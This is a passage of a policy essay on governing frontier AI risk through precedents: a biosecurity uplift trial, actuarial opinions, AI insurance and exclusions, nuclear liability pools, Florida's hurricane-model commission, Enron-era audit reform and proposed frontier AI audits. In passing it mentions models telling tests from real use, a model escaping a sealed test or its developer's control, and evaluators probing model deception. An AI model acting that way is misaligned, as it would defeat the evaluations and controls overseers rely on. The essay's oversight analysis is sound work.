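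Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial was too small. If AI made no difference and about 6.6% of novices succeeded either way, researchers would need roughly 600 people in each group, eight times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. By the time such a trial ended, developers would have replaced the models in it, as they have already replaced those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

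The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies founded. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Registration and blinding make its involvement less worrying, since a funder would have had little room to influence the main result once the plan was fixed.

### How much risk is acceptable

Statisticians can settle what Hong's trial shows, but whether it is reassuring depends on who has the burden of proof. The trial hasn't proved that AI helps novices make a virus, as people who fear AI might be asked to show. It also hasn't proved that AI doesn't help, as developers might be asked to show, because its interval includes a factor of 2.6. Congress put the burden for drugs on the manufacturer in 1962. Statisticians could not have settled that choice with data, because it depends on whether people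 would rather risk losing a useful product or risk releasing a harmful one.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on what the product is for. Regulators approve cancer drugs that kill some patients, because the disease would kill more, but they would not accept the same death rate from a headache pill. Similarly, a 1% failure rate may be fine if the failure is a clumsy translation but intolerable if it is working instructions for a pathogen. Patients can weigh a drug's risk for themselves, but most of the people killed by an engineered epidemic would have had no say in the model's release.

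Under the EU Code of Practice, developers decide what level of risk is acceptable for their own models. Statisticians could still ask them to state that level as a number before testing, run enough trials to show that the upper bound on the failure rate is below it, and report every run. A developer that promised a failure rate under 1 in 10,000 would then need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. It would also need evidence that the model could not tell those trials from real use, and nobody yet has a reliable way to get that evidence.

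## Signatures and prices: actuaries, insurers and AI risk

Insurers have to price the risk of a disaster before it happens, so they can't wait for a perfect test. Actuaries work out those prices, using records of deaths, accidents and investment returns to estimate what future claims will cost. They qualify by passing years of examinations, and their professional societies can expel them for misconduct. Like statisticians, they work with probabilities, but many of them also have to sign their estimates.

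### What an actuary signs

An insurer collects premiums now and pays some of the claims years later. The money it sets aside for unpaid claims is its reserve, and an insurer that reserves too little can look profitable until it runs out of cash. To estimate the reserve, an actuary studies how quickly the insurer paid claims from earlier years. If it usually pays 40% of a year's claims by the end of that year, and it has paid $20 million by the end of this one, the total will probably be about $50 million, so it needs a reserve of about $30 million. Real estimates are harder, because courts change how much they award and some claims, such as those for asbestos, arrive decades after the policy was sold.

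Nearly every American property and liability insurer must file a yearly opinion on its reserves with state regulators, signed by an actuary appointed by its board. The actuary can call the reserves reasonable, too low or too high, make an exception for some part of them, or decline to give an opinion. The actuary must also state how large a shortfall, in dollars, would count as serious, and comment on whether there is a significant risk of one.

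If the board replaces the actuary, the insurer must tell the regulator within five business days. It must then disclose any disagreement over the actuary's opinion during the previous two years. An insurer that replaces its actuary to get a more favorable opinion therefore leaves a record with the regulator, who can shut it down.

### Equitable Life

British law had required life insurers to appoint an actuary since the 1970s, but this did not save Equitable Life, a mutual society founded in 1762. Between 1957 and 1988 it sold pension policies that let customers turn their savings into an annuity, a yearly income for life, at a guaranteed rate. In the 1990s interest rates fell and people were living longer, so the guarantee became valuable. For example, savings of £100,000 might have bought £9,000 a year on the open market and £11,000 under the guarantee.

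Equitable responded by paying a smaller final bonus to anyone who used the guarantee, which left them with about the same income as everyone else. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it could not do this. The ruling cost about £1.5 billion. Equitable had little to spare because it had made a point of distributing its surplus to members. It looked for a buyer, found none, and closed to new business that December. In July 2001 it cut the value of pension policies by 16%.

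Lord Penrose's official inquiry reported in 2004 that Equitable had for years credited its members with more than its assets could support. Roy Ranson was the appointed actuary from 1982 to 1997, and from 1991 he was also the chief executive. So for six years, the person who was supposed to warn the board about the management was also in charge of the management. He had the knowledge and legal duty of a good inspector but lacked the independence, and few directors understood the actuarial work well enough to challenge him.

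The Treasury asked the economist Derek Morris to review the whole profession. His final report, in March 2005, found that actuaries had faced too little outside scrutiny, and recommended that their professional bodies stop writing the technical standards for their work. In April 2006 a new Board for Actuarial Standards took over writing them, under the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants. The professional bodies kept their examinations, ethics code and disciplinary hearings, under the council's supervision.

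If lawmakers ever require a signature before an AI model's release, they could copy the American rule on replacing the signatory. To avoid the British mistake, the person who signs for a model's safety should not also be responsible for its launch date.

### How many claims make a number believable

Actuaries use "credibility" as a technical term for the weight, from 0 to 1, that they give to a body of claims data. The term has nothing to do with whether the public believes them.

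The classic rule starts from how much a claim count varies by luck. If claims arrive independently and the average number is n, the standard deviation is √n, so the typical error is 1/√n of the average. About 90% of the time the count falls within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. An actuary who wants a 90% chance of being within 5% therefore needs

1.645/√n = 0.05, so n = (1.645/0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims.

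Data with at least 1,082 claims get full weight. Data with fewer claims get a weight of Z = √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims, and the remaining weight goes to another estimate, such as the rate for similar businesses.

| Claims observed | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 271 | 0.50 |
| 1,082 | 1.00 |

Suppose small law firms usually make 4 claims a year per 100 firms. An insurer covers 125 firms that draft contracts with AI, and 10 of them claim, which is 8 per 100. With only 10 claims, the actuary gives the new data a weight of about 0.10, so the estimate rises only from 4 to 4.4 per 100 (0.10 × 8 + 0.90 × 4).

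The rule doesn't help insurers price AI disasters. If one happened every ten years on average, collecting 1,082 would take more than 10,000 years. With no disasters to count, the data get a weight of zero, so the whole price comes from the "other estimate", which for a new technology is somebody's judgement.

The rule is a bit too harsh here, because quiet years carry some information. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, ten years without a disaster rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly chance above about 26%. Newer Bayesian methods can use that information. But ten quiet years don't rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. For a disaster costing $10 billion, the first implies an average cost of $1 billion a year and the second $1 million.

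Even ordinary AI claims are hard to price. The figure of 1,082 claims accounts only for how often claims occur. If their sizes also vary, with a standard deviation three times the average, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 3², to about 10,800. AI losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's false promise, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The technology also changes between policy renewals. A speaker quoted in Insurance Times, a British trade magazine, said that cyber insurers price 12-month policies from past claims, while AI has cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to minutes.

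### The market in 2026

Until recently most commercial policies didn't mention AI, so insurers were carrying AI losses they had never priced. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American liability insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

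Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* in September 2026 that more than 60 insurers had filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI. In October John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by selling cover, but W.R. Berkley's wording supports his warning.

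"Retreat" may be too strong a word so far. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG, which filed, said it had no current plans to use it. In September most insurers' policy wording still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Allen also cites a grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Some of those exclusions have little to do with AI. For example, a general liability policy doesn't normally pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved.

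Some insurers now sell explicit cover for AI. Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed target. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines.

The limits are low largely because so many customers depend on the same few models. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than twice that is below 1 in 500. If all 1,000 customers instead use one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing for everybody, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer must pay $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

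### What Anthropic told investors

The developers have the same problem on a larger scale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source told the paper that the figure was much lower. Semafor concluded that month that insurers lacked the capacity for risks of this size, and compared their position with the early days of cyber insurance.

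A year later Anthropic made a similar point to investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its share offering, which it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The company acknowledged that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

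Companies use a prospectus to disclose almost any danger a shareholder might later sue over, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what cover it has been able to buy. The chief executive and most of the directors must also sign the filing, and investors can sue them over a material falsehood in it.

The claim is also plausible given the sums involved. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024, according to the broker Aon. An engineered epidemic of the same size would cost more than 20 times that capital.

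### Allen's proposals

Allen makes four proposals in his CSIS paper:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance commissioners would form a working group with federal agencies to narrow the exclusions, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each policy covers AI.
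- Congress would prepare a federal fund for catastrophic losses, to sit above the industry's own money.
- Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems.

Allen argues that insurers can't see what their customers do with AI. He relies on nine tests of whether a risk is insurable, which the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of them outright. Allen is inconsistent about which three, listing loss frequency in one place and the average size of a loss in another. Both tests are about missing data, so the case for the database still holds.

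Allen rightly puts the database first, since it is the best of the four ideas. It would help most with frequent, modest losses, where a few years of reports could supply the hundreds of claims actuaries need. He goes too far when he suggests that AI reports mostly carry none of the security risks of reports on software flaws. A report of a chatbot inventing a medical code carries no such risk, but an account of how a model escaped a sealed test could help the next attacker.

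The verification proposal needs more caution because the nonprofit Fathom both developed the idea and paid for the research. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, doubt that there is a crisis. They expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyber risks. Allen replies that his database and verifiers would bring that market sooner, and that an unused fund would cost nothing. The second claim is doubtful, since a promise of rescue can make companies less careful even if the fund is never used.

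### Can insurers still set norms?

Insurers have shaped safety before. They sent inspectors to check boilers, founded the body that writes America's fire codes, and paid for the crash tests that changed car design. Lukasz Szpruch and colleagues argue in *Insuring AI* that insurers could do the same for AI by attaching conditions to coverage and modeling the risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an insurer with safer customers pays less in claims and can win business by charging less.

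The anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project is one of the best precedents, and is cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the AI governance research centre GovAI. From 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists had its members read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases. By 1989 they had 1,175 claims, about as many as actuaries require for full credibility. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries, most of them with two devices that track a patient's oxygen and breathing. Those devices became standard, and both deaths and anaesthetists' inflation-adjusted premiums fell, though other improvements in care also helped. The insurers had the data, but the profession turned them into a norm.

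AIUC is trying something similar with AI agents. It sells cover only to companies that pass its own standard, and outside testers repeat the checks every quarter. Risk models are also appearing. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, sorts possible AI disasters into six families in *Machine State of Mind*. Such a model gives insurers an organised way to guess, but it needs a check like the one Florida applies to hurricane models.

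The record of cyber insurance is mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits insurers' questionnaires with improving security at countless companies. In 2025, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded nearly the opposite, that insurers competed on price, checked little, and paid ransoms that may have financed more attacks. Their evidence is more worrying for AI, because a cyber insurer can at least ask whether a customer backs up its files, while nobody has an equally simple question that separates a safe frontier model from a dangerous one.

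A bigger difficulty is that a developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can do without the policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing models while carrying most of the risk themselves. Allen writes that for most businesses an activity that can't be insured is "effectively prohibited". That may be true of a small clinic whose landlord and lenders want to see a certificate, but it is plainly not true of these two companies. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and the company carried on. AIUC's top limit of $50 million is about what Anthropic took in as revenue every 13 hours in the first half of 2026.

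Insurers can therefore set norms for the companies that use AI much more easily than for those that build the strongest models. Insurers could reach the builders only if governments made insurance compulsory, as they have for car owners and nuclear plants.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American utilities didn't want to build reactors without insurance, and a pool of insurers would offer no more than $60 million. A government study in March 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That September Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy the $60 million of cover and promised up to $500 million more from the government. Victims could recover no more than that combined $560 million from anyone, which was 8% of the worst-case property damage.

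Congress later replaced the government's layer with industry money. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, reactor owners would owe up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Liability is still capped at that total, although Congress has committed to consider further help for victims.

This history suggests that premiums alone can't make a technology safe. An operator doesn't pay for damage above the liability cap, so premiums don't reflect it. The rules on reactor design came mainly from the federal agency that licensed each plant, and AI developers have no such agency. Removing the cap wouldn't solve the problem. Japan set no limit on an operator's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than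 80 times as much, and the government had to rescue the operator.

The shared layer did more for safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants, and the industry's mutual insurer has used the institute's ratings in setting premiums. Joseph Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that operators policed one another because a disaster at one plant could close them all.

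Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plants do, and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes a framework like Price-Anderson. An industry report that Allen cites describes a private layer of about $500 million below a shared pool in the low tens of billions, close to what nuclear plants have now. Allen also thinks Price-Anderson is the better model for his proposed federal fund because its layers keep the industry's own money at stake. But he sees the analogy as limited, since there are about a hundred reactors, all in known places under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

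That objection is strong for everyday failures, such as a flawed model that rejects good job applicants at thousands of firms, but weaker for the worst cases, such as a model being stolen or escaping its developer's control. Those failures would start at one of a handful of companies, which a regulator could find more easily than it finds reactors. A pool in which each company had to pay for the others' disasters would give them a reason to inspect one another.

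AI developers would find peer inspection harder than the utilities did. Most American utilities had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another plant was no threat. AI developers are rivals who guard their methods, so they would need an insurer or another neutral party to do the inspecting.

### What actuaries have published on AI

Actuaries have written mostly about AI as a tool for their own work. The Society of Actuaries published a primer on generative AI for its members in 2024, and the American Academy of Actuaries issued a paper the same year on how actuaries' professional duties apply when they use it. In Britain, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the Royal Statistical Society wrote a guide to ethical data science together in 2019. Regulators have had a similar focus. The bulletin on AI that US state insurance commissioners adopted in December 2023 covers insurers'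 own use of AI, not the systems their customers run.

Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, has covered AI risk outside the profession. One article discusses "silent AI" in policies that protect company directors and professionals, for example when investors sue an officer who relied on a chatbot's advice. The issue there is still who pays for a bad decision. None of these publications addresses whether a frontier model is safe to release, which is probably wise, since actuaries aren't trained to judge that.

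Actuaries could usefully sign a narrower statement. A law could require each large developer to appoint an actuary, under the American rules on replacement, to state every year the largest loss the company could cover from its insurance and its own assets. The actuary would need only the policies, the accounts and a list of the lawsuits, not a forecast of catastrophe. If the figure were $20 billion, legislators would know that taxpayers or victims would bear any loss above that, and could decide whether to allow this before the company released its next model.

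## Certifying a secret model: Florida's hurricane commission and audits of AI companies

When actuaries have too few claims to set a price, they need a model. For hurricanes, the model usually belongs to a private company that keeps its workings secret, and Florida has spent thirty years deciding which of these models to rely on. Frontier AI developers also keep their models secret, so Florida's method is worth examining.

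### Hurricane Andrew and the first models

Until the 1990s insurers priced hurricane cover mostly from their own past claims, and few severe storms had hit Florida's cities for decades. In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew cost insurers about $15.5 billion and bankrupted eleven of them. Applied Insurance Research, a small Boston firm that simulated storms on computers, had told clients within hours of landfall that insurers' losses might exceed $13 billion, and insurers soon wanted similar models.

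A hurricane model generates many thousands of imaginary years of storms. For each storm it estimates the wind at each address, the damage to a building of that type and the share that the insurer would pay. The average over all the years is the expected annual loss, which largely determines the premium. Suppose that only two kinds of storm threaten a $300,000 house. One has a 2% chance of arriving each year and does $30,000 of damage, and the other has a 0.5% chance and does $150,000. The expected annual loss is

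0.02 × $30,000 + 0.005 × $150,000 = $1,350.

A rival model that put the chance of the worse storm at 0.25% would give $975, or 28% less. Reliable records go back little more than a century, which is too short to tell whether such a storm comes every 200 years or every 400.

Florida's insurance department rejected some of the early models. In 1995 the state's legislature created a panel of experts, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to evaluate them, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". The commission's current rules are in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025).

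### Who inspects and who votes

The commission has twelve seats. Four go to officials: the state's insurance consumer advocate, its director of emergency management, and the heads of Citizens, the state-backed insurer, and of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers after bad storms. Three go to actuaries. State university professors of statistics, meteorology, computer systems, insurance finance and structural engineering hold the other five. Members are unpaid. Every two years they revise the standards, which fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability (how wind damages buildings), actuarial and computing.

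A separate Professional Team carries out the inspections. In November 2025 it had eleven members: three meteorologists and two each from statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computing. The modelling company does not choose or pay its inspectors. The state board that runs the hurricane fund hires them on contract and pays for the commission's work out of the fund, to which insurers must contribute.

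Before a visit, the team sends the company a letter listing what it wants to see. On site, it reads the data and code, examines any insurance claims the company has received since the last review, and watches a live run of the model. The live run makes it harder for the company to recalibrate the model just to pass the review. If the team finds a fault, it can comment on the company's proposed correction but can't tell the company how to fix it, so that inspectors don't have to judge their own repairs.

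The team reports whether the model meets each standard and records any disagreement among its members. The rules forbid the team to judge whether the model is appropriate. The commission decides that, voting publicly by roll call on each group of standards. A model that fails one standard fails altogether, but the company has 30 days to appeal.

This split makes sense because the inspectors have signed confidentiality agreements and can't explain in public everything they saw, so people would have to take a verdict from them on faith. The commissioners must ask their questions and vote in the open. In practice the two roles overlap, because some standards depend on words such as "justified", and a team that decides whether a choice is justified has already done much of the judging.

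Before the team arrives, the company's own qualified experts must sign a certification form for each of the six groups of standards. A Florida-licensed engineer signs for vulnerability, and a member of an actuarial society signs for the actuarial standards. The six experts certify that the model meets the standards, that the company's disclosures are accurate, unbiased and complete, and that nobody has swayed their opinion. A seventh person certifies that the whole document has been rigorously edited. The six experts sign again after every revision.

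These signatories are the company's staff or consultants, so they are not very independent. But the engineer could lose a licence over a false certificate, and the actuary could face discipline from a professional society. Staff at most AI developers risk less when they approve a model.

### Keeping the company's secrets

Under Florida's open-meetings law, a modelling company that explained its methods to the commission would also have been explaining them to its competitors in the audience. Since 2005 the commission has been able to close the part of a meeting that deals with trade secrets. Everyone leaves phones and laptops outside. The company hands out 18 numbered copies of its presentation and collects them at the end, along with any notes. The state records the session but keeps the recording confidential, and the commission may not vote until the public has returned.

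The company can also strike trade secrets from the team's written report. If the team disagrees that a passage is secret, the passage goes into an envelope, the team's leader signs across the seal, and the commission opens it in the closed session. The commissioners who vote therefore see the finding even if the company keeps it from the public.

Another rule stops the review from favouring one competitor. If the commissioners want public documentation that the standards don't already require, they have to demand it from every company.

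Secrecy rules bar inspectors from discussing the company's trade secrets with commissioners, who have to question the company themselves. Commissioners who don't know enough meteorology to ask the right questions may miss information they need.

### What approval does

Insurers didn't always have to use the methods the commission approved. Under the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2002), an insurer "may employ" the methods that the commission had found accurate or reliable. Today an insurer that asks the state to approve its home insurance rates "shall employ and may not modify or adjust" those methods. It can choose among the approved models but can't alter one to get a higher premium. Under its 2023 standards, the commission approved models from six companies or institutions, including a public model led by Florida International University.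 The public model goes through the same review and gives the state a source of estimates that no vendor controls.

The company must also report any difference between the model the commission approved and the one its customers use. Differences that change the expected loss in any ZIP code by more than 1% fall into the most serious category.

The state's power covers only rate filings. In 2006 Risk Management Solutions, now part of Moody's, released a version of its model that raised expected losses by about 40% along the Gulf coast and in Florida and the Southeast, because it assumed the next five years would be stormier than average. Florida kept its rate filings tied to the long-run version. But reinsurers used the new one to set their own prices, and Florida insurers can pass much of that cost on to homeowners. No hurricane hit Florida from then until 2016. That looks bad for the new version,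 though such a lull would have been very unlikely under the long-run models too.

It's also unclear how much approval proves. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets the commission's standards. Those standards do require companies to compare their results with losses from real storms, but two approved models can still give noticeably different prices for the same house.

The 2025 standards cover the use of AI for the first time. A company must document its AI policy, the kinds of AI system it uses in the hurricane model, the data that trained them and how it measures whether they work. If AI helps to write the software, the company must also list acceptable and prohibited uses, test the output, name the people responsible and report malfunctions immediately. These rules mostly require documentation and set no limit on how much of the model AI may build. Florida can do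 without such a limit because the model must still produce loss estimates that the team can check, whether people or AI wrote the code.

### Five empty seats

Steve Paris, a statistician at Florida State University, chaired the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in January 2025, and an insurance company's actuary was vice chair, according to the commission's *Commission Members* (2025). By 22 May both seats were vacant, as were those for meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance, according to a commission roster.

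This happened because, by law, Florida's elected Chief Financial Officer appoints those five members, and they serve only until that officer's term ends. Jimmy Patronis resigned as Chief Financial Officer at the end of March 2025 to go to Congress, and the state took more than three months to replace him. The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported that the five members had been "deemed ineligible to serve".

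The vacancies left the commission with seven members, exactly the number it needs to hold a vote. A single absence could prevent a vote, and one of the seven is the director of emergency management, who may be busy when a hurricane is coming. Hurricane Opal forced the commission to cancel a meeting in its first year. Members can join by phone, which reduces the risk.

The commission kept working despite its empty seats. On 11 June the remaining members had to choose someone to preside before they could review a model from Karen Clark & Company, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Agenda* (2025). In August the commission was still sending approval letters, on letterhead that listed the vacancies. In October it adopted the new standards, including those on AI, with no computer scientist voting.

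Governor Ron DeSantis appointed Blaise Ingoglia as Chief Financial Officer in July 2025, so the gap between officers explains only the first few months of the vacancies. A later roster of the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology lists all five seats as still vacant on 25 August 2026. Ingoglia was finishing a term that ends in January 2027, so anyone he appointed late in 2026 would need to be reappointed almost immediately.

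The damage so far is probably modest, because the inspecting team still had its statisticians, meteorologists and computer scientists. But the people who vote on a model's meteorology can no longer consult a colleague who understands it. The first models subject to the AI standards were due by 1 November 2026, with votes planned for May to July 2027. A law that let members stay until they were replaced would have prevented most of the problem.

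### Andersen at Enron

Florida's hurricane commission lost experts from among its voting members. Accountants had a different problem in 2001, when highly qualified auditors had grown too close to the company they were auditing.

American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have an independent accountant audit their financial statements. Enron, a Texas energy company, used Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world. Andersen had the knowledge, the licences and a long record. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, about $1 million a week in total. Many Andersen staff worked full time in Enron's headquarters.

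Enron used partnerships run by its own chief financial officer to hide debts and inflate profits. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner whose job was to advise audit teams on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of the deals. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. That November Enron admitted overstating several years' profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

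Andersen's Houston staff had shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but clients had already left. Most of Andersen's 28,000 American employees had never worked on Enron.

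The collapse left four large firms, which made the survivors harder to punish. In 2005, prosecutors settled a criminal case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought one reason was the fear of being left with three firms.

### The auditors' auditor

The accounting profession largely supervised itself, with audit firms reviewing one another's work, until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine a firm or bar it from these audits. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, so the firms it inspects don't control its budget.

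Florida gives most of the seats on its hurricane commission to experts because it wanted people who could understand a model. Congress wanted audit regulators who wouldn't protect their former colleagues, so it allowed exactly two of the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to be accountants.

The law also changed auditors' relationship with their clients. An auditor may no longer sell services such as bookkeeping or designing financial computer systems to a company it audits. The partner in charge must hand over the audit to someone else after five years. No one who worked on a company's audit in the previous year can be its chief executive or finance chief. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors does the hiring.

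The new system has had mixed results. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the law passed, and that these firms had tended to do worse work than those that stayed. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although they deliberately pick riskier audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million after some of its partners obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for those audits.

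A clean audit opinion also covers less than many people assume. KPMG signed off on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and the bank failed 14 days later. The opinion covered whether the accounts were fairly presented, but the bank collapsed because depositors ran. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI company had told the truth about its safety tests without confirming that the model was safe.

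### Auditors inside AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to information that isn't public. Published in January, the paper proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and that a finding lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. It describes four levels of assurance:

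- Level 1 is the best current practice, and the recommended minimum for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 needs more inside information, relies less on the company's word and covers more of the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between jobs in auditing and at developers. They would also have to work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor.

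The proposal sensibly adapts the accountants' rules, and its authors have unusual expertise. Some also have an interest in it because their employers would do or sell this sort of work, as Abbott's theory of professions would predict. None of the paper's eight design principles gives an auditor a veto over a release.

Two companies have since given outsiders somewhat more access. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

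A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining how models behave and how they work internally. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Staff from three of the four organisations co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.

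| | Florida's hurricane commission | US company audits | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner | The state | The company's independent directors | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who sees the secrets | Inspectors and commissioners | The auditor, and PCAOB inspectors for some audits | Six METR staff | Each assessor, within its scope |
| Who can cut a report | The company, but commissioners still see the disputed parts | Nobody, but the auditor publishes little | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information |
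| Who can block the product | The state, for rate filings | The regulator, for share sales | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access well but overstates its power, because bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish. METR's freedom to publish is still an advantage, since bank examiners' reports are secret.

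Auditors who work inside a company can also grow too close to it, as Andersen's staff did at Enron. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis, and he reported a culture of excessive deference to the banks. Rotating METR's six people every year or two would reduce this risk, if METR has enough staff to do it.

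A developer has a good reason to redact a passage explaining how to defeat its safeguards, but not one that is merely embarrassing. Readers can't tell which kind was removed. Confidential review like Florida's would solve much of this problem if a government body could read the redacted passages and state publicly whether the cuts were fair.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Its law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

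The first difficulty will be finding auditors. Unlike accountants, AI auditors have no licensing exam, no century of practice and no board that can bar them, although *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation scheme with tiers and specialities. Accounting firms can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but most couldn't judge a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. METR could judge the test better, but it is small and already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it became the main auditor for each, Illinois might hesitate to bar it for a mistake, much as prosecutors hesitated to charge KPMG.

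Independence will be hard to define in such a small field. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire may still do excellent work, but Sarbanes-Oxley rules bar accountants from auditing a company in which they own shares, and an AI rule should probably also cover ownership ties to a competitor.

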